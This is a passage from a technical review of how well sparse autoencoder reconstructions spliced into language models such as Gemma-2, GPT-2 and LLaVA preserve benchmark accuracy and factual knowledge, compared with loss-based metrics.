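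If the drop is larger than the null test accounts for, a second control checks whether any error of that size would have caused it. This control adds a random vector to each original activation, scaled to the length of the dictionary's error at that token, and runs the model on the result. If accuracy falls just as far with the noise, the size of the error is enough to explain the drop. If accuracy falls further with the reconstruction, the dictionary's errors probably lie along directions the model uses for the task.

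The kind of noise used as a control matters. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes moving an activation step by step towards a target and recording where the model's output changed sharply. On average, this happened at step 41.1 when the target was another real activation, 41.5 when it was the SAE reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was a random activation. GPT-2's output was less sensitive to movement towards a random activation, so a badly chosen noise control could disturb the output too little and make the dictionary look worse than it is.

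A fairer control draws noise with the same covariance as real activations, so the noise varies most in the directions where they do. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) includes such a baseline. Errors from ordinary SAEs raised KL divergence about as much as the matched noise did. Errors from SAEs trained to preserve the model's outputs had little effect when small but raised KL divergence steeply when larger. These results cover only KL divergence in one small model, and an error with the same average effect as noise could still be unusually harmful to one ability.

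Ablating the activation also checks whether the task needs the site at all. Suppose the original model scores 60%, the spliced model 58%, and the model with the activation set to zero 57%. Retention is high, at 94%, but the site contributed only three points, and the reconstruction preserved one of them. Dictionaries on a single MLP are particularly prone to this problem.

The last control is an unspliced model with the same average loss as the spliced one. It could be a smaller model from the same family or an earlier checkpoint from the original's training, which Bushnaq and colleagues' conversion from loss to training compute already identifies. If this control model also scores 50% on the task, the spliced model is about as good at the task as its loss would suggest. If the control model scores 58%, splicing has damaged this ability more than the increase in average loss would suggest.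 Of all the controls, this one tests most directly whether loss predicts the survival of an ability. Published splicing results rarely, if ever, include it, perhaps because few model families come in enough sizes or with enough saved checkpoints.

### Testing the latents is a different test

Much SAE evaluation doesn't involve running the model on reconstructions. Of the eight metrics in SAEBench (Karvonen et al.), only loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when an unedited reconstruction replaces its original activations.

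Most of the others examine the latents. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on a handful of latents to see whether they identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Automated interpretability has a language model describe a latent and then predict when it will be active. The absorption metric looks for latents that are unexpectedly inactive on some examples of their concept, such as a latent for words starting with S that is inactive on some of those words. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) set chosen latents to zero and measure the effect on a classifier, without running the language model again.

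RAVEL and the unlearning test do run the model, but on edited latents. RAVEL copies latent values from one entity to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. The unlearning test sets biology-related latents to negative values, and the score improves if the model then fails questions about dangerous biology but keeps its other knowledge. A high unlearning score means that an edit removed an ability, which is almost the reverse of showing that abilities survive reconstruction.

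There are good reasons to test latents separately from reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on three simple behaviours. It found almost no correlation (−0.11 to −0.01) between reconstruction error and how often the effects of individual latents predicted the wrong direction of their combined effect.

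A good score on latents also need not mean that the model can run on the reconstruction. The clearest evidence comes from Chanin, who audited six of the evaluations in SAEBench. In one check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its pattern of activity but wrote another latent's direction. The last two columns of the table show the scores before and after the shuffle. The signal-to-noise column comes from a separate experiment, in which Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and divided the spread between their scores by the fluctuation within each training run.

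| Metric | Signal-to-noise | Score, intact SAE | Score, shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 | – | – |
| KL divergence | 10.4 | – | – |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.4 | – | – |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | 5.4–6.6 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Sparse probing, standard version | 2.8–4.2 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 3.5–3.9 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
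| TPP, 10 latents | 1.1–1.6 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 2.6 | 0.697 | 0.290 |

The shuffled SAE scored essentially full marks on automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing, because these tests only use the encoder. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal did a similar shuffle and spliced the result into their models, the loss gap rose substantially in all three. A dictionary can therefore score well on these three tests even when its reconstructions are badly wrong.

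Chanin also ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Scores on the larger version of sparse probing varied little, with a mean of 0.800 and a standard deviation of 0.002. TPP with 50 latents had a standard deviation of 0.021 on a score of 0.094, so two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to mean much. More seriously, TPP and SCR scores with 500 latents both fell as SAEs trained for longer, and in a test on artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends using neither TPP nor SCR.

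In an audit of four SAEs, reconstruction error distinguished them most consistently, followed by the two measures that involve splicing. Two of the SAEs had 50 active latents per token and two had 100, a difference that directly affects reconstruction error. The result favours loss figures, which are repeatable and take little compute, but even a perfectly repeatable metric can miss the ability someone cares about. The audit didn't cover behaviour-level tests, so there is no comparable figure for how well benchmark accuracy would separate the same SAEs.

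### What loss figures can certify

Can a loss figure ever be enough on its own? Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make the most formal attempt, a certificate that an SAE preserves a model's predictive behaviour. It starts from the fact that the original model's loss can't exceed the spliced model's loss plus the average absolute difference between the two:

$$L_{\text{original}} \;\le\; L_{\text{spliced}} + \text{average}\,|L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{spliced}}| + \text{corrections}$$

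The corrections allow for limited data and for new text that needs latents absent from a calibration sample. The SAE passes if the right-hand side is below the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

That bar is very low. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of 16.97 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats). The original model's loss was 5.29 bits, on short passages and with a smoothing step that raises it somewhat. The loss gap enters the bound twice, once inside the spliced loss and once as the difference. Leaving out the corrections, an SAE can pass as long as

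$$5.29 + 2 \times \text{gap} < 16.97$$

which allows a gap of 5.8 bits, or about 4 nats. Delisle and Tan's gaps, by comparison, were 0.08 to 0.24 nats. A gap of 4 nats would leave the correct token with less than 2% of its original probability.

The SAE at layer 20 passed the certificate once the evaluation had 450,000 passages, yet the spliced model agreed with the original on the top token at only 36% of positions and kept about half of the original's above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag. The SAEs at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 failed, and would have failed with any amount of data. Failing the certificate means the model has been reduced to something close to guesswork or worse, but passing it is very little evidence that any particular ability survives. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal are fairly careful to limit their claim to average predictive risk. Their bound also isn't needed to certify the original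 model, since measuring that model's loss directly gives a much tighter one. A certificate with a stricter threshold, such as the loss of a much smaller language model, would be more useful.

Even small differences in standard metrics can be misleading. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2. The SAEs in each pair shared the same starting weights, training text and target of 32 active latents, but one had an extra training term meant to preserve whatever a simple linear predictor could recover from the activations. The SAE with the extra term had about 11% less of the distortion that the term targeted, and slightly lower reconstruction error. It also passed a test that its KL divergence on ordinary text was no worse than its partner's, within a set margin.

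But the same SAEs did worse on indirect object identification, a standard test of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. This drop did not show up in the reconstruction error, the sparsity or the average KL. Deshpande proves that this can happen in a simple case, where two reconstructions have the same squared error and the same number of active latents, but each damages a prediction that the other preserves better. A behaviour-level test can detect the damage because it measures the specific behaviour that got worse.

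### When the reconstruction lowers the loss

*ScopeSAE* uses gradients to estimate which layer's activation matters most for the prediction at each token, and reconstructs only that activation. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, its reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, a negative loss gap that corresponds to a loss recovered of 103%. An ordinary TopK SAE raised the loss by 0.10 nats.

The effect doesn't depend on leakage from the correct next token, which the method uses to choose the layer. When the experiment used the model's own top prediction instead, the loss still fell by 0.21 nats.

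ScopeSAE gave the lower loss but a much higher KL divergence from the original model, 495 against 109 for the TopK SAE. Those numbers are far too large to be nats per token. They are probably sums over 512-token passages, which would make them about 1.0 and 0.2 nats per token.

The improvement came from tokens where the original model's top prediction was right. Loss fell by 0.44 nats on those tokens and rose by 0.14 on the others. The reconstruction seems to have made the model more confident in its existing predictions, which lowers the average loss if those predictions are right often enough. In another experiment, training the decoder further to match the original model's outputs reduced the KL figure from 495 to 98, and the loss gap went back up to +0.07.

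The paper argues that the bottleneck removes parts of the activation irrelevant to the prediction, and treats the high KL as a result of sharper predictions rather than a fault. That may well be right if the goal is a better predictor, but the more confident predictions still differ from the original model's. KL divergence detects this difference, and a paired test would too wherever it changed an answer.

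### What behaviour tests miss

Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so retention would still be 100% if splicing cut the probability of every correct answer from 99% to 70%. Harder questions make such losses easier to detect, as does recording the probability of the correct answer as well as whether it ranked first. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends using next-token probabilities because they also reduce the noise in the estimate.

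Coverage is a harder problem, because nobody has a complete list of a model's abilities to test. A multiple-choice exam, for example, doesn't measure whether the model still refuses a dangerous request or can follow an argument for ten pages. Average loss on varied text responds a little to almost any damage, including damage nobody thought to look for, so it makes sense to report it alongside the ability tests.

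A benchmark can also measure less than its name suggests. Models can answer some reading questions without the passage, so a spliced model could do well on them even after losing the ability to read it. Even if every answer matches the original model's, the spliced model might have computed some of them differently.

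## How much benchmark accuracy survives when one layer is replaced?

Multiple-choice exams are probably the easiest ability test to run on a spliced model, but few researchers have published results from such tests. The clearest figures come from Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced one layer's activations in each of three Gemma-2 models with reconstructions from Gemma Scope SAEs, then tested the models on the MMLU exam.

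| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, spliced | Drop (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 5.1 | 79% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 5.8 | 87% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 1.2 | 97% |

Guessing among MMLU's four options would score 25%, so the 2B model lost about a fifth of its above-chance accuracy when one layer was replaced, or roughly 700 correct answers on 14,000 questions. The 9B model lost more points but started with higher accuracy. Its drop is a little over a quarter of its original lead over the 2B model.

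The two larger drops are clearly real. If we ignore the pairing between answers, each change has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The 27B model's drop of 1.2 points is only about twice that, so the true drop could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.3 points, which corresponds to a retention between 95% and almost 100%.

Larger models may tolerate splicing better, but the dictionaries differed too, and with only one dictionary per model there is no way to tell which difference mattered. The 2B and 9B models had SAEs with 16,384 latents at layer 12. The 27B model can't have had the same set-up, because Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for only three of its 46 layers (10, 22 and 34), each with about 131,000 latents. They also trained those SAEs on twice as much text. Relative to the length of the activation, the 27B dictionary was about four times as wide as the 2B one and six times as wide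 as the 9B one. Layer 12 is also almost halfway through the 2B model but less than a third of the way through the 9B.

Chen and colleagues also used HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so it measures changes in accuracy much less precisely. A change of a point or two is within the margin of error unless the original and spliced models agree on nearly all the questions.

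### 99% of the loss, 79% of the exam

How do the MMLU results compare with the usual loss figures? Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a web page about an SAE for the same model, layer and width, lists a clean loss of 2.94 nats, a spliced loss of 3.05 and an ablated loss of 12.44. The loss gap is 0.11 nats, close to the 0.089 that Delisle and Tan measured for this model with their own, much more briefly trained SAE. Loss recovered is

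$$1 - \frac{3.05 - 2.94}{12.44 - 2.94} = 98.8\%$$

(Gemma Scope has SAEs of several sparsities at this site, so Chen and colleagues may have used a different one. The comparison is approximate.)

The same splice loses about 1% on the loss-recovered scale and about 21% on the retention scale because the two scales have very different zero points. Zero loss recovered here means that the model's predictions are about as bad as random guessing over its whole vocabulary, while a model with zero retention still writes fluent English but guesses between A, B, C and D. A model could lose all its knowledge of law and medicine and still be very far from zero loss recovered.

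The drop in accuracy may not need a special explanation either, because a general disturbance to the model's predictions could have caused all of it without the dictionary having lost any particular kind of knowledge. Neuronpedia also lists a KL divergence of 0.10 nats between the spliced and original models. In Felicio's compressed models, a divergence of that size came with changes to between 4% and 18% of top-ranked tokens. A net loss of five answers in a hundred is within that range, although the KL figure comes from general text, not exam questions.

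High loss recovered is poor evidence that a model can still pass an exam, yet researchers often continue to treat it as sufficient evidence that the model's behaviour is intact. For example, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports average loss recovered of 98.3% for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 77.6% of the variance explained, and concludes that the reconstructions "preserve the model's predictive behavior across all layers". That may be true of next-token prediction on average, but the Gemma-2 2B splice lost a fifth of its exam performance even though its loss recovered was probably slightly higher.

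### Letting the model adapt to the dictionary

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to repair this damage. They fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices with far fewer numbers to train. They trained these corrections with the SAE in place and fixed, so that the model learned to work with the reconstructions.

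Across a range of sparsities, dictionary widths, model sizes and layers, the adapters closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap. On MMLU, they recovered about 26 to 33% of the lost points. The 2B model regained roughly 1.5 of the 5.1 points it had lost. The 27B model regained only 0.3 or 0.4 of a point, which is smaller than the standard error, so its percentage is unreliable.

This is decent evidence that loss and accuracy can move together. Training that lowered the average loss also raised the MMLU score. Because the language model and the dictionary were the same before and after, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between different models would be.

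The ranges suggest that the MMLU score may have recovered more slowly than the loss, but they are also compatible with the same underlying rate of recovery. Dilution would predict a slower recovery on MMLU, since an adapter can reduce the average loss most quickly by fixing common tokens. However, the 30 to 55% range for the loss covers many more settings than the three MMLU comparisons, and the MMLU percentages are noisy even for the smaller models.

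The partial recovery suggests that some of the original MMLU drop probably occurred because later layers made poor use of information the reconstruction still contained. Those layers were trained on exact activations, and a reconstruction may contain the same information in a slightly unfamiliar form. An adapter can correct for that. It has a much harder time making up for information that the reconstruction has dropped altogether, although the model could sometimes infer a missing detail from other tokens.

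There is a cost for interpretability. Once the adapter is in place, the weights have changed, and an explanation of the adapted model may not hold for the original. McDougall and colleagues tried the opposite approach on a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which was to leave the language model alone and fine-tune the dictionary. Their training objective combines reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the original and spliced models:

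$$\frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}}{1+\beta}$$

Here MSE is the reconstruction error, $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the KL term, and $\alpha$ rescales that term to the same size as the error. The KL term pushes the latents towards whatever the model uses for its predictions. It is an average over tokens, so abilities that few tokens depend on still have little influence on it.

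### Two reading tests on GPT-2

The Gemma results come from dictionaries trained on fairly long passages. An older study of GPT-2 small shows how badly dictionaries trained on short passages can perform. In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, Anders and Bloom (2024) tested SAEs that Bloom had trained on 128-token passages of web text. Each SAE had about 24,000 latents and reconstructed the residual stream at one layer.

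They spliced in one SAE at a time and ran 1,000 items from each of two reading tests. In LAMBADA, the model supplies the last word of a short passage. In the Children's Book Test, it reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing common noun in the next sentence.

| Test | Original accuracy | Early layer spliced | Late layer spliced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 26.6% | Little change | Clearly lower |
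| Children's Book Test | 41.9% | About 0% | About two thirds of the original |

On LAMBADA, the early layers' dictionaries preserved accuracy better than the later ones. The pattern reversed on the Children's Book Test, where the early dictionaries eliminated the model's ability to do the task. LAMBADA results alone would therefore be misleading about which layers are safe to replace.

Prompt length is the likely reason. When Anders and Bloom ran the SAEs on 1,024-token passages of web text, the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the loss gap stayed reasonable up to about position 128, then rose sharply. The effect was worst in roughly layers 1 to 4. Twenty sentences of a story are much longer than 128 tokens, so the missing noun usually comes at a position beyond those the SAE was trained on. LAMBADA passages mostly fit within 128 tokens.

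It is less clear why the early layers suffered most. A reader of the study suggested that position vectors were the cause. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to the token's embedding, and an SAE trained on 128 positions was not trained on the vectors for later ones. Anders thought this probably accounted for most of the error before the first layer, where the activation consists only of the token and position vectors. After that, the activations are about ten times larger and the position vector is a small part of them, so Anders doubted that it could explain the rest. Splicing also severely cut the probability of the right answer on a group of Children's Book Test prompts with unusually large activations around layers 2 to 5.

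Whatever the mechanism, the result reflects the dictionary's training more than any special difficulty with filling in nouns. GPT-2 might well have kept the ability on a shorter story. Longer training passages should help, and the Gemma Scope SAE on Neuronpedia was trained with a context of 1,024 tokens, eight times as long. That raises the limit but doesn't remove it, and many current uses of language models involve far longer prompts.

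Measuring loss on the Children's Book Test would have shown this failure, since the spliced model's loss there was much higher than the original's. A loss gap measured on 128-token passages would have been misleading.

Loss was a worse guide to accuracy on LAMBADA, where knowing how much splicing had raised the loss on a passage gave almost no help in predicting whether the answer had survived. Anders and Bloom sorted the items into four groups, according to whether the original and spliced models each got the answer right. All four groups had roughly the same distribution of loss changes and of reconstruction errors. They also found that splicing at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was lower at layer 11.

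The loss in that comparison seems to be averaged over the whole passage, while accuracy depends only on the last word, so the effect on that word is again diluted, this time within a single prompt. The change in the correct word's log-probability did differ between the groups, as it almost had to, but even that measure was imperfect. On some items, splicing made the correct word less likely, yet the model switched to it because the words it had ranked higher dropped even more.

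Splicing also didn't pick on the same LAMBADA items at every layer. A passage could lose probability on its answer when one layer ran on reconstructions and gain it when another did, and Anders and Bloom call the errors "quasi-random". If the dictionaries had all been missing something that certain passages needed, one would expect those passages to fail repeatedly. The LAMBADA damage therefore looks more like noise than like the loss of a distinct ability. (With 1,000 items and an accuracy near 27%, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so small differences between layers shouldn't carry much weight.)

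### Reconstructing the picture or the question

The tests so far used only text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which also accepts images, and found the largest gap between loss and accuracy of any study here. An image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the vectors for the words. Researchers can therefore substitute dictionary reconstructions at the image tokens, the text tokens or both.

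An SAE was trained at each of layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 on 1.5 billion tokens of images and captions. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents, of which only five on average were active per token. On held-out captions, the loss recovered was fairly competitive with published figures for text-only SAEs.

The benchmarks were MMMU and MMMU-Pro, which consist of difficult exam questions about images, and A-OKVQA, which asks questions about pictures that require general knowledge. Splicing in the reconstruction at only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly. Splicing it in at every token, including the text, reduced accuracy to nearly chance, and the model no longer gave coherent responses.

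Rajaram and colleagues attribute the collapse to training their SAEs on captions and simple instructions, which look quite different from multiple-choice exam questions. This is plausible, and there is independent evidence that the choice of training text matters a lot. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on medical text explained more variance and recovered more loss than general-purpose ones.

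But five active latents per token is also very few. Delisle and Tan allowed 64. A picture occupies many tokens, so a model can perhaps tolerate a rough reconstruction of each, while a single word in a question, such as "not", can reverse the answer. Either explanation would produce the same benchmark scores, but measuring the loss gap on the exam questions themselves could separate them. A very large gap would mean the caption loss was measured on the wrong text, as in the Children's Book Test. A small gap would be more worrying, because loss would then have failed to reflect the damage to accuracy even when measured on the right text.

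The good result on image tokens also deserves some suspicion. In a separate experiment, Rajaram and colleagues set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time and rated the coherence of the model's description of the picture. This was catastrophic at early layers but had a negligible effect after layer 12. They infer that by then the model has moved the image information it needs into the text tokens. If so, a splice at the image tokens of layers 16, 20 or 24 replaces activations that the model has mostly finished using, and even a terrible dictionary might do little harm there. The result at layer 8 is a much better test of whether the SAE captured the picture.

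### Newer dictionaries and missing tests

Results on the newer open dictionaries are scarce. In their 2025 survey, Shu and colleagues complained that nobody had adequately measured how reconstruction errors affect the text a model generates, and this still seems largely true. McDougall and colleagues measure Gemma Scope 2's fidelity by loss gap and unexplained variance, on text like Gemma 3's pretraining data. They hope others will study how much the part that the reconstructions miss matters in practice, which they list as an open problem.

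Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), with 50 or 100 active latents per token. They demonstrate several uses, such as steering the model by adding a latent's direction to its activation. Steering keeps the error term in place, so it doesn't test whether the model can run on the reconstruction.

*Qwen-Scope* also uses latents to compare benchmarks, and this use depends more directly on how much accuracy survives. It records which latents are active on each benchmark question and treats the resulting set as a fingerprint of the abilities the benchmark tests. Two benchmarks with similar fingerprints would then be partly redundant. But if the dictionary leaves out something the model needs for one of them, the fingerprint leaves it out too, and the benchmarks could look more alike than they are. Running both benchmarks on the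 spliced model would be a sensible first check for such omissions.

People also apply these dictionaries to models other than the ones they were trained on. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a Qwen-Scope SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to study the instruction-tuned version. The SAE explained only about 50% of the variance in the instruction-tuned model's activations. An earlier check had given 82%, but it had used activations from the wrong layer. An off-the-shelf dictionary's published scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well it reconstructs activations in a particular study.

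*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) has the closest thing to a recent benchmark test, a fidelity check on 500 test examples using Gemma Scope SAEs. Replacing one selected activation with its reconstruction changed the model's samples-F1 by at most 0.014. This score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the labels the model gives each example match the correct ones. Averaged over ten layers, agreement between the outputs with and without the replacement ranged from 87.3% to 97.5% across conditions.

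In the worst condition, about one output in eight changed, but the overall score barely moved. Most of the changes must have cancelled out or made no difference to the score. This is a very mild splice, because it replaces a single activation and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Chen and colleagues' MMLU drops are more relevant to anyone who wants to run a whole text through the dictionary.

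A reward model offers a particularly cheap test, since its output is a single number that rates a response. *SteerRM* (2026) takes SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, applies them to a reward model, and measures how far the reconstruction moves the score:

$$\Delta r = |f(h) - f(\hat{h})|$$

where $f(h)$ is the reward computed from the original activation and $f(\hat{h})$ is the reward computed from its reconstruction. This is a proper test of output, although the size of the shift isn't quite the right thing to measure. People mainly use reward models to choose between responses, so a shift of the same size and direction in every score would be harmless, and a much smaller shift could reverse a close comparison. Counting reversed preferences would be more informative.

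The Llama-3-8B splice by Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal had the lowest retention of the text-only results. It kept only about half of the model's above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag, though it ran with fewer active latents than the SAE had in training. Together with the Gemma results, this puts retention for a single-layer splice between about 50% and 97%, on a handful of models and two benchmarks. That range is too wide to assume a value for an untested dictionary.

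Published accuracy figures under a single-layer splice are even rarer for mathematics and code. The nearest evidence is the small loss gap that Lieberum and colleagues found on formulaic mathematics problems. This is weak evidence that a spliced model can still solve them, because one wrong number among many routine tokens would barely raise the average loss. The same is probably true of code, where one wrong variable name can break an otherwise correct program.

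## Does factual knowledge survive?

An exam such as MMLU tests facts together with reading and reasoning, so the points Gemma-2 lost there could have come from any of them. Facts need a separate test because they may be the easiest thing for a dictionary to lose. Very few sentences depend on a particular fact, such as which country Lyon is in, while almost all depend on grammar.

SAE training gives rare directions little weight, and facts can be very rare. If a direction is present in a fraction $p$ of activations, and its squared strength averages $s^2$ when present, leaving it out raises the average squared error by roughly $p \times s^2$. A direction present at one token in a hundred therefore counts 10,000 times as much as an equally strong one present at one token in a million.

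Facts have some protection because splicing doesn't change the model's weights, which store most of its factual knowledge. On the usual account, early layers identify the city a name refers to, then MLPs in later layers look up facts about the city and add them to its activation. An early reconstruction therefore only has to preserve the city's identity, and the city comes up more often than any single fact about it. Reconstruction could also partly succeed if, for example, a dictionary with no latent for Lyon reconstructed the name as a generic French city. The model could then still name Lyon's country but not its rivers.

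### Forty cities in GPT-2

The most direct test is *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024), which used a model that was already old. It took its questions from *RAVEL* (2024), a data set that lists entities such as cities and several attributes of each.

GPT-2 small has limited factual knowledge, so each prompt began with five worked examples, such as "Toronto is a city in the country of Canada", and stopped before the answer for a sixth city. A second set of prompts did the same for continents. Chaudhary and Geiger kept only the cities whose name is a single token and for which GPT-2 got both answers right, which left 40. They then replaced the residual-stream activation at the city token only and checked whether the answer was still right.

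They tested four dictionaries: a TopK SAE from OpenAI, one from the set by Bloom that had failed on long stories, and two from Apollo Research. Apollo trained its two "end to end", to match the model's output instead of copying its activations. One of these also had to match the activations at later layers (downstream matching). The table gives the squared reconstruction error on the country prompts and the share of answers that survived. Layer numbers start at zero, so layer 1 is the second of twelve.

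| Layer | Dictionary | Squared error | Countries kept | Continents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | 152 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | Bloom | 551 | 56% | 47% |
| 1 | End-to-end | 2,246 | 67% | 35% |
| 1 | End-to-end, downstream matching | 2,130 | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | OpenAI | 644 | 88% | 90% |
| 5 | Bloom | 937 | 77% | 86% |
| 5 | End-to-end | 2,383 | 84% | 76% |
| 5 | End-to-end, downstream matching | 2,354 | 83% | 61% |
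| 9 | OpenAI | 2,305 | 91% | 96% |
| 9 | Bloom | 27,878 | 67% | 51% |
| 9 | End-to-end | 5,277 | 95% | 95% |
| 9 | End-to-end, downstream matching | 2,570 | 88% | 91% |

Every dictionary lost some facts at these layers, but some lost far more than others. OpenAI's SAE did best at layers 1 and 5 and worst at layers 6 and 7, where 70% to 81% of the answers survived.

The sample is small. The published fractions correspond to 112 country prompts and 128 continent prompts, which must repeat the same 40 cities. If we count cities instead of prompts, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 5 points, and one near 50% has a standard error of about 8. The gap between 95% and 56% is still clearly real, but a gap between 88% and 84% could easily be sampling error.

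The choice of cities also makes the damage look somewhat worse. The test included only cities that GPT-2 originally got right, so splicing could introduce errors but had no wrong answers to correct. GPT-2 probably got some of the 40 right by such a small margin that any disturbance would change the answer.

Late layers, on the other hand, are too easy a test. Chaudhary and Geiger note that after layer 7 GPT-2 is moving its knowledge of the city away from the city token. Layer 11 is the last, so no later attention layer can read that token. OpenAI's and Bloom's SAEs both scored 100% at layer 11, although the squared error of Bloom's was almost 850,000. The scores at layer 9 are therefore much weaker evidence of a good dictionary than those at layers 1 and 5.

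### Where reconstruction error gives the wrong order

Within a layer, the SAE with the lowest error usually had the best recall, as OpenAI's did at layers 1 and 5. Among the other SAEs, error predicted recall poorly. At layer 1, the plain end-to-end SAE had four times the error of Bloom's but kept more of the countries. The two end-to-end SAEs had errors within about 5% of each other, but one kept 67% of the countries and the other kept 1%. At layer 5, the end-to-end SAEs had nearly four times the error of OpenAI's but lost only about 4 or 5 points more on countries.

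One reason is that much of the error in an end-to-end SAE is harmless. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, who trained the two Apollo dictionaries, found that their reconstructions were far too short. At the site that Chaudhary and Geiger call layer 5, those of the plain version had on average 31% of the original activation's length. Even if such a reconstruction pointed in exactly the right direction, its squared error would be

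$$(1 - 0.31)^2 \approx 48\%$$

of the activation's squared length. GPT-2 rescales each activation to a standard size before an attention or MLP layer reads it, so the missing length matters much less than the error suggests. (It still matters a little, because later layers add full-sized outputs to a stream that is now too small.)

The layer 1 results for the plain end-to-end SAE are also odd because it kept 67% of the countries but only 35% of the continents. Losing detail about a city should affect the country answers first, because the continent is the coarser fact. Without the SAE, GPT-2 gave the correct continent for every one of these cities. The reconstruction must have kept enough information about many cities for the model to name the country, yet the model still got the continent wrong. So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the dictionary dropped the information. The activations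 in the two prompts differ slightly, which could explain some of the 32-point gap but probably not all of it.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

Braun and colleagues wanted latents that matter for the output, so they put the SAE into the model during training, kept the model's weights fixed, and minimised

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

Here $y$ is the original model's output distribution, $\hat{y}$ is the spliced model's, and the second term is the usual penalty on the latents' strengths. No term compares the reconstruction with the activation it replaces.

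End-to-end training makes dictionaries much more efficient, as measured by average loss. At layer 6 in Braun's numbering (layer 5 in the table), an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token to keep the rise in loss to about 0.145 nats, while an end-to-end SAE needed 28.

The risk is that the spliced model reaches similar predictions by a different route. Braun and colleagues found that activations in later layers were much further from the originals with an end-to-end SAE than with an ordinary one. Two end-to-end SAEs with different random seeds also learned quite different latents, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce nearly the same outputs. The version with downstream matching adds a penalty on the squared error at every later layer:

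$$\frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

where $l$ is the layer of the splice, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the original and spliced activations at layer $k$. With this term, the later activations were about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE.

End-to-end training could lose a fact. It rewards reproducing the direction for Lyon only where the model's predictions depend on it, whereas ordinary training rewards this every time the name appears. Few sentences that mention Lyon depend on its country, so end-to-end training rewards preserving a rare fact even less often. But it could also help preserve facts, because it gives more weight than squared error does to a faint direction with a large effect on the output. Which effect is larger for facts is an empirical question.

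The average loss would not show whether factual knowledge survives, because most tokens don't depend on the facts in question. At the layer 1 site, Braun's SAEs with downstream matching raised the loss on web text by only 0.015 or 0.039 nats, depending on how sparse they were. If losing a fact adds 4.4 nats to the loss each time the model needs it, a rise of 0.015 could come from losing the needed fact at about one token in 290. Far fewer tokens than that depend on a city's country or continent.

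Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, which cut the loss gap by 20 to 50%. Karvonen kept the squared error because training on KL alone tends to make the reconstruction worse. This fine-tuning also substantially improved RAVEL scores for ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Output-based training therefore needn't harm factual knowledge, although RAVEL tests edits to the latents rather than plain recall.

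### Did one dictionary really forget every city?

The 1% and 0% at layer 1 lead Chaudhary and Geiger to conclude that this SAE "destroys the knowledge entirely". End-to-end training doesn't explain this loss very well, although it could explain a loss of facts in general. The version with downstream matching should stay closer to the original computation than the plain version, but it did far worse.

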